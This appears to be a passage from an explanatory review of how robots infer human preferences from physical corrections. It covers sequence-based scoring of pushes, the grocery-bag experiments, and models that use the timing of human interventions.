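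An experiment with ratings instead of pushes provides a cleaner test. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants first learned whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

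Each dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third round, which was the same for all the dogs:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
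|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues call this feedback policy-dependent because it depends on how the learner currently behaves as well as on what the teacher wants.

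They argue that it is also a sensible way to teach. A trainer can praise an imperfect action while it is still an improvement, then criticise it once the learner can do better. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action is a gain of 1 for a learner that usually picks the worst action, but a loss of 1 for a learner that usually picks the best. A robot that treated the early praise and later criticism as independent verdicts on the middle action might conclude that the trainer was undecided, even though the trainer had been consistent.

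Correction models already contain part of this idea, because they compare the bent path with the robot's current plan. But they leave out the person's expectations. All the dogs were doing the same thing when they were rated, and only their records differed.

A robot's track record also affects how people physically correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Participants could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they chose. For half of them, 75 per cent of the robot's planned motions would have succeeded, and for the other half only 25 per cent. The faulty plans had the same mix of errors in both groups.

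Participants failed to correct 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's mistakes and 11.3 per cent of the incompetent robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and let more of its mistakes pass. Participants also interrupted 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's correct motions, compared with 2.0 per cent of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

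Everyone in this study had the same goal. If pushes depended only on the person's preferences and the robot's current plan, as the product assumes, these rates should have been about the same in both groups. The difference also can't be due to the robots learning different things, because neither robot learned. Participants thought their corrections were training the robot, but it started each trial on a path the researchers had fixed in advance.

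Wang and colleagues treat more than 1,950 corrections as independent in some of their own tests, but they warn that corrections by the same person could be highly correlated. Each person made about 32 corrections. If the correlation among them were only 0.1, then by the formula for correlated errors, all 1,950 would provide about as much information as 470 independent corrections. The figures for missed and unnecessary corrections are less affected by this problem because those tests used one rate per participant.

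None of these experiments measured the correlation between the errors in successive pushes, so a designer can't take a value of r from them. They do show that the current plan doesn't fully summarize the past.

### When independence does no harm

Multiplying the likelihoods of the pushes is exact if their errors are unrelated and each push makes sense by itself. A person who lowers a mug, waits for the robot to replan and then decides whether to push again comes close to meeting these conditions. So does someone who can fix the whole problem with one push. Li and colleagues accept that in simple situations a single correction is enough to show what the person wants. Pushes by different people are also less likely to reflect the same grip or habit, though people may share a misunderstanding about where the robot is heading.

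Correlated errors do not always spoil the estimate. If every pair of errors has the same correlation and all the pushes are equally precise, a plain average is still the best way to combine them. The correlation affects only how much the average should count relative to the prior. With a very weak prior, a robot that wrongly assumes independence would still arrive at nearly the same weights, and only its level of certainty would be wrong. This matters little if the robot just follows its best estimate, but a great deal if it uses its uncertainty to decide when to be careful or which situation to learn from next.

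Being too sure of the right answer does little harm until the preference the robot should follow changes. Suppose each of ten pushes is six times as likely if the person wants the mug carried low as if they want it high. Treated as independent, the pushes multiply the odds by about 60 million. If they are worth only about 1.8 independent pushes, they should multiply the odds by about 26. The robot carries the mug low in both cases, and the first person is satisfied. But if someone who prefers the mug high takes over, the overconfident robot may need ten equally strong pushes in the other direction to return to its starting odds.

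## How can a robot learn from a whole sequence of pushes, and does it work?

A robot that interprets pushes one at a time can misread any push that makes sense only as part of a larger plan. The alternative is to calculate a single probability for the whole sequence. Li and colleagues developed a method for this in 2021 and tested it in two small experiments, one with simulated robots and one with real robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. For each candidate set of reward weights, the robot scores the pushes it received and compares that score with the best score the same number of pushes could have achieved.

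### Scoring a sequence

In the methods described so far, each push bends whatever plan the robot has at the time. Li and colleagues keep bending the same trajectory instead:

ξ′₁ = ξ₀ + μA⁻¹U₁

ξ′₂ = ξ′₁ + μA⁻¹U₂

and so on, up to the last of K pushes. As before, ξ₀ is the robot's initial plan, U₁ and U₂ contain the forces of the first and second pushes, and μA⁻¹ spreads each force along the path. The changes accumulate. If the first push moves the left arm by ten centimetres and the second moves the right arm by ten, ξ′₂ includes both movements.

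The robot then scores these trajectories together. For three pushes, the score is

D(θ) = δ²R₁ + δR₂ + R₃ − λ(‖u₁‖² + ‖u₂‖² + ‖u₃‖²)

Li and colleagues call D the accumulated evidence. R₁ = θ · Φ(ξ′₁) is the reward of the first bent trajectory under the weights θ, and R₂ and R₃ are the rewards of the next two. The discount δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of earlier trajectories. The last term is the person's effort, weighted by λ.

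Each part of the score reflects an assumption about people. The score includes the earlier trajectories because Li and colleagues think people care about what happens along the way. For example, someone moving the grocery bag would not crush it to save a push later. The score includes effort because people don't usually push a robot without a reason, so weights that make the pushes look pointless are probably wrong.

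In the two-arm example from the previous section, person A dislikes squeezing the bag and person B doesn't care. Moving the bag takes one push that squeezes it and another that restores it. With a discount of 1 and no cost for effort, A's rewards after the two pushes are −1 and 4, so D is 3. B's are 2 and 4, so D is 6. But B also gets higher scores than A for most other things the person could have done, so doubling D doesn't make B twice as plausible.

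The robot therefore has to ask how good the sequence was by each person's own standards. In the exact model, the probability of a sequence is exp(D) divided by the sum of exp(D) over every possible sequence of K pushes. With real forces and real arms, that sum is an integral too large to compute, so Li and colleagues replace it with its largest term:

P(ξ′₁, …, ξ′ₖ | ξ₀, θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

D*(θ) is the highest score that any K pushes could have achieved under the same weights. The probability now depends only on how far the person fell short of that best score. A perfect sequence gets a value of 1, a sequence that is one point short gets 0.37, and one that is three points short gets 0.05. (These values no longer add up to one over all sequences, but Bayes' rule needs only their ratios between candidates.)

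The effort the person actually spent cancels when the robot compares candidate weights, as it does for a single push, but the effort in D*(θ) does not. If some weights imply that the initial plan was already ideal, the best sequence under those weights is to leave the robot alone, which requires no effort. Any actual pushing is then worse than that best sequence, so those weights lose probability.

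### Reading the two bag pushes together

The two-arm example is small enough to compute the exact sum. At each of two steps, the person either pushes or does nothing, which gives four plans. If the person does nothing, the bag stays as it was and the next trajectory has the same reward as the last.

| First step | Second step | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
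| Nothing | Squeeze | −1 | 2 |
| Squeeze | Nothing | −2 | 4 |
| Squeeze | Restore | 3 | 6 |

For A, the probability of squeezing and then restoring is e³ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e³), or 0.930. For B, it is e⁶ / (e⁰ + e² + e⁴ + e⁶), or 0.865. A robot that started with equal probabilities now gives A a probability of 52 per cent. When it multiplied separate probabilities for the two pushes, it gave A only 26 per cent.

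Because D is a sum, exp(D) is a product with one factor per push, as in the independent model. The numerators of the two models are identical here, at e³ for A and e⁶ for B, so the models differ only in their denominators.

The independent model normalises each push separately and multiplies the results. Multiplying out its two denominators also gives four terms, and three of them match the table. The fourth replaces "nothing, nothing" with an impossible plan, in which the person does nothing at the first step but still has the bag in place and in good shape at the second. This plan scores 4 for both people. That is more than the 3 points available to A, and the model in effect gives the plan 73 per cent of A's probability. B's real pushes score 6, so the plan gets only about a tenth of B's probability. A therefore appears to have passed up a better option, and the robot concludes that the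 person is probably B.

Cumulative bending and the shared normaliser therefore link the pushes. With cumulative bending, the second trajectory has to start from wherever the first one ended, which rules out the impossible plan. The shared normaliser then compares the person's sequence only with other complete sequences. If people could choose each trajectory without regard to the one before, the joint model would become a product again.

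The robot also has to revise its estimate after each push. After the squeezing push alone (K = 1), both models give B a probability of 77 per cent. When the restoring push arrives, the joint model rescores the whole sequence and B falls to 48 per cent, while under the independent model it falls only to 74 per cent. The joint model corrects the misreading only after the second push, so a robot that replans after every push could still squeeze the bag before then.

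Removing the bias leaves very little evidence. After five identical episodes the probability of A is only 59 per cent, and it would take about 40 episodes to reach 95 per cent. That is reasonable, because both people would nearly always make these two pushes. A lower discount δ separates the two people slightly more, because the squeezed trajectory then counts for less. After one episode, the probability of A is 53 per cent with δ at 0.5 and 56 per cent with δ at 0.

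If the maximum replaces the full sum, even this small difference disappears. Squeezing and then restoring is the best plan for both people, so both have a shortfall of zero and a value of 1, and the robot stays at 50 per cent however many episodes it observes. The sum distinguishes between the two people because it includes second choices, which the maximum ignores. B has a fairly attractive second choice, leaving the bag squeezed, and so would sometimes take it.

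Under this approximation, a robot can learn only from options that people turn down. Suppose the person could also have pushed the first arm again, giving a progress of 1.2 and a distortion of 2. That plan would score 6.8 under B, which is 0.8 more than restoring the bag. It would score −2.2 under A, so restoring the bag is still the best plan under A. The robot now gives A a probability of 69 per cent, because the person restored the bag even though squeezing it further would have scored higher under B. Real arms allow a continuous range of pushes, so close alternatives like this should be common.

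### Finding the best possible sequence

The hard part of the method is computing D*(θ). The robot has to decide when each of the K pushes would happen, which is a discrete choice, and how strong each would be and in what direction, which are continuous choices. Standard optimisers, which handle continuous choices well, do badly when discrete and continuous choices are mixed.

Li and colleagues split the problem in two:

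1. Pick K push times at random, skipping any combination already tried.
2. Hold those times fixed and use a gradient-based optimiser to find the forces that give the highest score.
3. If the score beats the best so far, store it along with the times and forces.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

The robot can run the search before anyone touches it, because the search needs only the robot's initial plan, a candidate θ and the constants in the score. It does this for a sample of candidate weights and stores the results. When a push arrives, the robot bends the trajectory, adds up D for each candidate, looks up the stored D* and applies Bayes' rule. These steps take little computation.

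The robot needs a separate stored value for each number of pushes, K, and a new set of values for each initial plan. The number of possible timings also grows quickly with K. A motion with 50 timesteps has 1,225 ways to time two pushes and 230,300 ways to time four. Random sampling covers a small part of those 230,300, though neighbouring timings probably give similar scores.

An incomplete search can bias the robot's estimate. If the search misses the best sequence for some candidate, the stored D* is too low, the person's shortfall looks smaller than it was, and the candidate's probability comes out too high. An error of one point multiplies that probability relative to the others by 2.7. Errors of the same size for every candidate would cancel, but the best sequence is probably harder to find for some weights than for others.

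The search must also be limited to sequences that a person could physically produce. In the two-arm task, that means pushing one arm at a time. If the optimiser could move both arms with one push, the robot would again compare the person's pushes with an impossible alternative.

### Waiting for the final trajectory

There is a simpler way to avoid judging a push too early, which is to wait until the person has finished. The robot then ignores the order of the pushes and compares the final trajectory with its initial plan:

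P(ξ′ₖ | ξ₀, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′ₖ) − λ‖ξ′ₖ − ξ₀‖²)

This applies the intended-trajectory model of a single push to the combined result of all the pushes. Li and colleagues consider the coactive learning method of Jain and colleagues the closest earlier example because its robot updates its weights after the person has corrected the whole trajectory. Other researchers have let people adjust a few key points along a path, so that the robot passes through the corrected points on its next attempt.

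In the small bag example, this works about as well as the joint model. The bag ends up in the right place and in good shape, which is worth 4 to both people. If the possible endings are the starting position, the squeezed bag and the restored bag, the robot assigns A a probability of 53 per cent.

The two drawbacks are that the robot learns nothing that could help with the current task and that the final trajectory may not be what the person wanted. The arm keeps moving during corrections, and the person can fix only one aspect of its motion at a time. Li and colleagues point out that the robot ends up keeping the right distance from the obstacle in some stretches and holding the bag properly in others, but doesn't do both throughout.

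Suppose the final path makes full progress but has an average distortion of 0.4. Under A, this path is worth 2.8 and a flawless path is worth 4. Under B, both are worth 4. If the robot compares only these two paths, the flawed one has a probability of 0.23 under A and 0.5 under B, so the robot assigns B a probability of 68 per cent. It treats the remaining distortion as the person's choice, although no series of one-armed pushes could have removed it. The joint model avoids this mistake as long as its search covers only sequences the person could perform.

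More recent data also suggest that one comparison between whole paths can discard useful information. Wang and Fitzgerald trained neural networks on single corrections and measured how far the inferred probabilities for the robot's goal were from a target distribution centred on the true goal, where zero is a perfect match. The mismatch was 0.70 when they compared the average values of the corrected and planned paths, and 0.07 when they compared the paths at 30 matching points. Both methods did badly with a linear formula in place of the networks (1.70 and 1.57), so the extra detail helps only if the model is flexible enough to use it.

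### Two experiments

Li and colleagues compared three models: one scores the whole sequence, one treats the pushes as independent, and one uses only the final trajectory. In both experiments, they assigned each participant a preference by explaining which features mattered most and showing a motion that followed it. They asked participants to make the robots behave as well as possible with as little effort as possible. Each model then had to identify the assigned preference from a short list of candidates.

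In the online experiment, 15 people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. Each scenario had one or two robots, shown as moving points. Participants could correct only one robot at a time, by selecting it and steering it with the arrow keys, so these corrections were not physical. The robots began by heading for the wrong goal. The reward depended on reaching the right goal, avoiding a danger zone, keeping the journey short and, when there were two robots, keeping them the same distance apart.

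The sequence model was the most accurate in both scenarios, though with one robot the final-trajectory model had comparable accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that a person can bring a single robot close to its ideal path, so the finished path contains enough information about the preference. With two robots, the final-trajectory model became much less accurate. While the person steers one robot, the other continues uncorrected, and even the best series of corrections leaves flaws in the result.

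In the second experiment, two Franka Emika Panda arms carried the grocery bag, nearly full, towards a container on the right of the table. Nine people each completed five episodes, pushing and pulling the arms, again one at a time. They had to redirect the bag to a container on the left without squeezing or stretching it. The features were the choice of container, the shape of the bag, contact with nearby household objects, and the length of the path. The robots started with the wrong destination and gave no weight to the shape of the bag.

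There were three candidate preferences, so guessing would have been right about 33 per cent of the time. The episode counts below follow from the percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Correct episodes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.2% | ±22.0 | 37 |
| Independent pushes | 31.1% | ±27.0 | 14 |
| Final trajectory only | 53.3% | ±13.3 | 24 |

The spreads appear to be standard deviations across participants. They are wide partly because one misread episode changes a person's score by 20 points. Li and colleagues don't report a significance test for these differences, but they are large even for a sample of nine people. If the three sets of scores came from separate groups, the sequence model's lead over the independent model would be about 4.4 times its standard error, and its lead over the final trajectory would be about 3.4 times. But the same people contributed to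 all three sets, and a test that accounted for this could raise or lower these figures.

The independent model did no better than guessing, but its errors followed a pattern. According to Li and colleagues, the correct preference was sometimes the most probable at first, but not after more pushes arrived. They attribute this to the model misinterpreting the first push, as in the two-arm example. Under the sequence model, the correct preference remained the most probable throughout in the results combined across participants, although the model still got 8 of the 45 episodes wrong.

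Like the sequence model, the final-trajectory model avoids judging the squeezing push by itself. It was right in ten more episodes than the independent model. The sequence model was right in 13 more than that, so in this task the intermediate trajectories seem to have contained a good deal of information that the final one lacked.

### What the experiments leave open

These results are good evidence that a robot should judge linked pushes together, but they give much weaker support for using accumulated evidence to link them.

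One reason is that the instructions closely matched the model. Participants had to make the robots behave as well as possible with minimal effort, which is nearly what the score rewards. People at home have their own preferences and may not have settled them before they start pushing. They also get distracted, change their minds and stop when the result is good enough. The researchers also chose a task in which nobody could correct everything at once, so it was bound to expose the weakness of the independent model. The experiments don't show how often ordinary corrections are linked this tightly.

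The short list of candidates also made the task easier. A robot choosing among three preferences needs only to pick the one that explains the pushes best, even if it explains them poorly, so 82 per cent accuracy doesn't show that the robot could estimate how much the person minds a squeezed bag. Mengxi Li, the lead author, lists this among the method's limits in a doctoral thesis, *Learning to Adapt for Intelligent Robot Behavior* (2023). Inference time grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With four features and ten possible values for each weight, there would be 10,000 candidates instead of three, each needing its own offline search.

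Li describes a continuous range of weights as a further challenge, but the formula doesn't need a list of possible weights. D is linear in the weights, and D* is the largest of many linear functions, so the logarithm of the approximate probability has no separate peaks where a search could get stuck. A robot could improve its estimate step by step, moving the weights towards the feature counts of the person's sequence and away from those of the best sequence. But the best sequence changes with the weights, so every step would need another search, this time with the person waiting. The result would also be a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

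Designers must also set several constants by hand, including the discount, the penalty on effort, and the size and shape of the bending. These choices can change what the robot learns. In the mug example, suppose the penalty on effort is a quarter of the squared change in the height count. If someone lowers the count from 8 to 6 in one push, the best-fitting weight on height is −1. If they do it in two pushes of one unit each, it is −0.3 with a discount of 1 and −0.5 with a discount of 0.

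The mug ends up at the same height every time. With a discount of 1, the height after the first push counts as much as the height after the second, so someone who cared a lot about height would have started with a big push. A person who nudges the arm cautiously to find out how it responds therefore looks like someone who hardly cares. The inference also depends on where one push ends and the next begins, which isn't obvious when a person keeps hold of the arm and varies the force.

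Errors that a person repeats or never fixes are still a problem too. Suppose the first of five pushes accidentally moves the mug sideways and the person leaves it there. Each push bends the trajectory left by the previous one, so all five trajectories include the shift. Suppose also that the shift lowers each trajectory's score by one point for someone who minds it and by nothing for someone who doesn't. Ignoring the effort of fixing the shift, a robot using a discount of 1 calculates that the pushes support "doesn't mind" 148 times as strongly as "minds". A discount of 0.5 reduces this to about 7 times. Scoring each push separately and multiplying the probabilities can favour "doesn't mind" in much the same way. Scoring pushes together helps when they belong to one plan, but it doesn't help the robot recognise an error that the person keeps repeating.

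The score also doesn't match the robot's behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a robot that replans after updating its weights, but the formula keeps bending the original plan. If the new plan differs from the bent one, the person's next push responds to a motion that the score doesn't include. The independent model, by contrast, compares every push with the plan the robot had at the time. A more complete method would account for the robot's changes of plan while still treating the person's pushes as parts of a sequence.

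### Later work

The closest follow-up is a 2023 study by Hoegerman and Losey. Losey also worked on the 2021 study. Participants saw a motion, then physically corrected a robot arm to teach it that motion. Hoegerman and Losey varied two parts of the learning method: how the robot approximated the normaliser, and whether it treated the corrections as independent or dependent. They expected the dependent versions to be more accurate, reasoning that people's corrections build on one another.

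Varying both parts is important because a robot can link the pushes correctly and still lose information through a crude normaliser, as the two-arm example shows. The original experiments compared ways of handling sequences but did not test whether the advantage depended on using the maximum. Nobody appears to have repeated the grocery-bag experiment with a larger group or with preferences that participants chose themselves.

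Most later research has gone in other directions. Mehta and Losey's robot learns a reward with neural networks instead of a list of features. It stores each correction with the robot motion it changed, and the networks learn to score the person's version above slightly altered copies of that version. The method needs no candidate weights, and the person can mix corrections with demonstrations and rankings in any order. But it has nothing like the shared normaliser, so a correction that squeezes the bag would presumably still teach the networks that squeezing is good, until a later correction taught them otherwise.

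Song and colleagues cite the 2021 method in their 2026 work on classifying brief contacts, but they model time within a single push. Their network processes a short history of the force and the robot's motion. Its estimates of which way a person wanted to guide the arm had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.64 for a simpler network without that history. The course of a push therefore seems to contain information that a snapshot lacks, but this comparison doesn't test for links between one push and the next.

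Their robot also accumulates changes to its path, but with a safeguard that the 2021 formula lacks. While a contact lasts, the robot keeps updating its estimate of how far the person wants the path to move, and each time it adds only the change since the previous estimate. If the estimate stays at five centimetres for a second, the path moves by five centimetres once. This prevents the robot from counting one long push many times when it changes its path. However, the system does not learn reward weights, so it doesn't show how much evidence about preferences such a push should provide.

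Researchers have also tried to make individual corrections more robust or less ambiguous, which reduces the need to interpret them together. StROL, a 2024 method that Ngui and colleagues cite as related work, uses stability analysis to make online learning less sensitive to noisy and suboptimal corrections. Ngui and colleagues' own method reduces ambiguity by letting people move objects instead of moving the robot. Neither method is designed for cases where a person has to make one thing worse before making another better.

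Larger collections of corrections now exist, though they don't necessarily contain the sequences that a better test would need. Wang and Fitzgerald used data from more than ten times as many people as took part in the grocery-bag experiment, but each corrected motion has only one intervention. A robot can study what happened before and after that intervention, but not how a second push in the same motion might complete or repair the first.

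## What does the timing of a correction add?

A person who corrects a robot ten seconds into a motion has already watched it for ten seconds without touching it. Most of the methods described so far, including the one that scores whole sequences of pushes, learn little or nothing from that time. Under the one-line rule, for instance, the path doesn't bend without a push, so Φ(ξ′) equals Φ(ξ) and the weights stay the same.

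A person's decision not to correct the robot can also be evidence of what they want. In the mug example with the exact normaliser, the effort penalty is a quarter of the squared change in the height count. Someone with a weight of −1 on height is then 0.37 times as likely to leave the mug alone as someone who doesn't care about height, and someone with a weight of −3 is about 0.0001 times as likely. A robot that sees no push should therefore treat a strong preference for a lower mug as unlikely.

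But repeating this calculation at every timestep would be a mistake, because a person who stays still for a second hasn't made ten separate decisions to approve of the motion. People may tolerate a motion for a while, begin to doubt it and only then step in. Doing nothing just before a push therefore means something different from doing nothing ten seconds earlier.

### Good enough until the person steps in

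Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) proposed an early method for using this evidence in *Learning from Interventions*, and the same researchers expanded it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that people regard some actions as good enough, leave the robot alone while it sticks to those, and take over as soon as it doesn't. The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and compares it with a threshold B:

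- Well before a takeover, the robot's actions were good enough, so Q should be at most B.
- Just before a takeover, they were bad, so Q should be above B.
- During a takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

The penalty for breaking the first condition is max(0, Q − B). If B is 0, an action with a cost of −0.3 is good enough and incurs no penalty, while an action with a cost of 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.4. Silence therefore sets an upper limit on an action's cost without implying that the action was ideal.

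Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a model car with a human supervisor who could take over the driving. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. These steps cover about three metres, which matches how far ahead the car plans. The car learned to avoid collisions consistently on a sharp right turn after 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the human. A car that learned only from the takeovers needed 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the human, but it weaved and its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier. Most of its examples were emergency recoveries, whereas the first car had also learned from the smooth stretches where nobody intervened.

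The supervisor in this test was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In simulations, the car learned less well when the supervisor intervened too readily or too reluctantly, and an inconsistent supervisor limited how well it could learn to drive.

Ordinary people also let mistakes pass. In their 2025 study of competent and incompetent robots, Wang and colleagues advise designers to be warier of a lack of correction when the robot is competent, but their figures are inconsistent. The incompetent robot had 48 faulty plans and 16 sound ones, so the rates of missed and unnecessary corrections imply that about 26 per cent of its uncorrected motions were mistakes. For the competent robot, which had 16 faulty plans and 48 sound ones, the rates imply 1 per cent. The study reports 4.1 per cent for the incompetent robot and 7.1 per cent for the competent one.

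If the labels of the two groups were swapped, all these rates would roughly agree, but the finding that people missed more of the incompetent robot's mistakes would be reversed. The study is good evidence that the meaning of a person's silence depends on the robot's record, but it doesn't settle whether silence is more trustworthy with the competent robot or the incompetent one.

### Comparing the robot with what the person would do

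A person might also tolerate a poor action because they couldn't do much better themselves. In *RLIF* (2023), a simulated expert intervenes with a fixed probability when their own action is better than the robot's by more than a threshold δ. The paper warns that real people may not behave this way.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that people usually have to decide before they see what the robot does next. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter intervenes because they expect a collision. They are less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. For a person who would take action a, the probability of intervening is

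P(intervene | s, a) = F(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

In this formula Q is a value, so higher is better. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and F is the bell-curve probability used earlier for noisy comparisons. The person might choose various actions, so the full model averages over them, weighting each by its Boltzmann probability.

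Suppose the person's own action is worth 5 and c is 2. With a plastic jar, they expect the robot's action to be worth 4, so they intervene with probability F(−1), or 0.16. With a glass jar, they expect it to be worth 1, so the probability is F(2), or 0.98. They are therefore about 37 times as likely to leave the robot alone with a plastic jar as with a glass one. A robot that didn't know what the jar was made of could learn a lot from being left alone, provided the person expected a collision. If they thought the robot would steer around the jar, it could learn little about the material from their not intervening.

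Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore train two neural networks, one for how the person would act and one for what the person expects of the robot. Every moment of a recording helps train both, because the person either intervened or didn't. The actions people take during an intervention also train the first network. The method needs no reward function, because under the Boltzmann formula a difference in value equals a difference in the logarithms of two action probabilities.

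In a test where a robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, the method reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts. Methods that mainly imitated the person improved little. In a separate study with ten participants, who intervened around 30 to 40 per cent of the time, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network.

Participants steered the arm with a game controller, so these weren't physical corrections, and pushing a heavy arm might involve a different trade-off. The researchers also set c by hand, to values from 3 to 150 depending on the task, so it is a tuning constant and not a measure of people's patience on a common scale.

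### Doubt that builds up

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current state, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the recent past matters. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the researchers compared each robot action with the best one available. The robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people took over at that moment, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which its progress had stalled or reversed.

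Their model makes an intervention more likely when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V is the value of the robot's situation and δ is now the least progress that people will accept. They compared this rule with one based on the quality of the current action and with random guesses at the true intervention rate, using data they had held back from fitting:

| Basis of the prediction | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions predicted |
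|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted were false alarms. A robot that treated every stall without an intervention as approval would still be drawing a strong conclusion from weak evidence.

The end of an intervention can be informative too. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes people taking over as the robot struggles to enter a difficult stage of a task and handing back control once the robot is past it, so the start and end of the intervention mark where the task is difficult. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the robot displays what it would do next while the person is in control. The method treats the displayed actions as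 rejected if the person keeps control and as accepted if the person lets go.

### Inferring a goal from the moment of intervention

These studies used remote controls or simulated supervisors. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) instead studied people who took hold of the robot's arm. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people in the shape-placing task of the 2025 study, which had reported on 60 people.

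The robot in their analysis doesn't know where the person wants the shape to go, so it considers a grid of possible goals. If the arm is heading straight for one of these goals, someone who wants the shape there has little reason to intervene. An intervention is therefore evidence for other goals. With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)

where g is a possible goal, t is the time of the intervention and ξ is the robot's planned motion.

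The probabilities come from a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences. For each moment, it receives seven features of the robot's motion relative to a possible goal, such as whether the arm is moving directly towards it and how easily an observer could tell where the arm is going. The network estimates the probability that the person has intervened by that moment, and the increase since the previous moment is the probability that the person intervenes at that moment. It predicted interventions better than a version that used only path efficiency, the usual basis for Boltzmann models. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved some of its predictions, so people may pay more attention to where the arm is heading than to how far it has to go.

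A second model ignores timing. It uses the position and speed of the gripper at the start of the correction to predict where the person will let go, and infers the goal from that. The researchers then combined the two:

P(g | timing and position) ∝ P(timing | g)^0.8 × P(position | g)^0.2

The exponents add to one, so the result is a weighted average of the evidence on a logarithmic scale. If timing and position each favour a goal by three to one, the combination also favours it by three to one. Multiplying them as independent evidence would give nine to one. The researchers chose an exponent of 0.8 because it gave the lowest error in a trial on their data.

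For corrections that began in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the planned motion, the combined model inferred the goal significantly better than either model alone. When the data also included corrections that began in the last 10 per cent, the combined model did worse than the position model alone. By then the arm is usually close to the goal, so the place where the person takes hold of it already indicates the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot had data on where the person let go.

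Late corrections were common. The later study by Wang and Fitzgerald kept only corrections that began in the first 90 per cent of the motion, which left 876, about a quarter of the total. In this task, timing helped the robot guess the goal sooner, but only in the minority of cases where people didn't wait until the end.

### Comparing moments before and after the intervention

Wang and Fitzgerald (November 2026) turn the whole recording into comparisons. After the intervention, the corrected motion should be better than the plan it replaced, as in the methods described earlier. For the period before it, they tried two hypotheses: that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person intervenes, or that it rises to a peak and then falls. Because nobody can observe the peak, they alternate between estimating its position and refitting the values.

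Each hypothesis can produce comparisons between neighbouring moments only, or between every earlier moment and every later one. The researchers trained a neural network on each set of comparisons and tested it on two tasks. One was inferring the goal, with the same measure of mismatch as before, where zero is perfect. The other was predicting how many seconds remained until the person intervened. The results below are for corrections held back from training, and the errors in seconds are averages over four settings:

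| Comparisons used for training | Mismatch with the true goal | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected and planned motion, at 30 points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Falling value, neighbouring moments | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Falling value, all pairs | 0.22 | 1.14 s |
| Peak then fall, neighbouring moments | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| Peak then fall, all pairs | 0.50 | 1.20 s |

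The correction itself was the best guide to the goal, and the period before it was the best guide to when the person would step in. Wang and Fitzgerald also combined the two best methods by training separate networks and averaging their scores. On each task, the combination did about as well as the better of the two, with no significant improvement. It did significantly better on both tasks than a version of MILE that they adapted to learn values instead of actions.

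Comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing all pairs under both hypotheses, although for the falling value the difference in goal inference was within the margin of error. If every moment is worse than the one before, it is also worse than all the earlier ones, so the two sets of comparisons differ only when the hypothesis is partly wrong. Suppose the robot gets worse, recovers and gets worse again, so that the values of six successive moments are 6, 5, 4, 9, 8 and 7. One of the five neighbouring comparisons is wrong, but nine of the 15 pairs are, because each of the first three moments is worse than each of the last three. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that an intervention gives more information about recent, local changes than about the order of everything that came before.

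Wang and Fitzgerald score each possible goal by averaging the log-likelihoods of the comparisons instead of adding them, so a long recording doesn't count as more evidence than a short one. The drawback is that ten seconds of waiting count as no more evidence than two. The robot's confidence instead depends largely on training. The researchers trained the networks to produce a bell curve around the true goal, and they chose its standard deviation of three centimetres.

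### Does the order of events matter?

To check whether the predictions depended on how the values changed over time, Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the values in each recording and repeated the timing test. The error rose significantly for five of the six models in their final comparison. The exception was the model trained on 30 points of the corrected motion, which had learned nothing about the build-up to an intervention.

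This is evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show that people's doubts accumulate. Shuffling also hides which value is the latest, so even a model that relied on the last moment alone would do worse. A better test would keep the most recent values in place and shuffle only the older ones. The success of the falling-value model is also partly due to its training, because a value trained to drop at every step towards an intervention works rather like a countdown. Every recording in the test ended in a correction, so the models only had to predict when someone would intervene, not whether they would.

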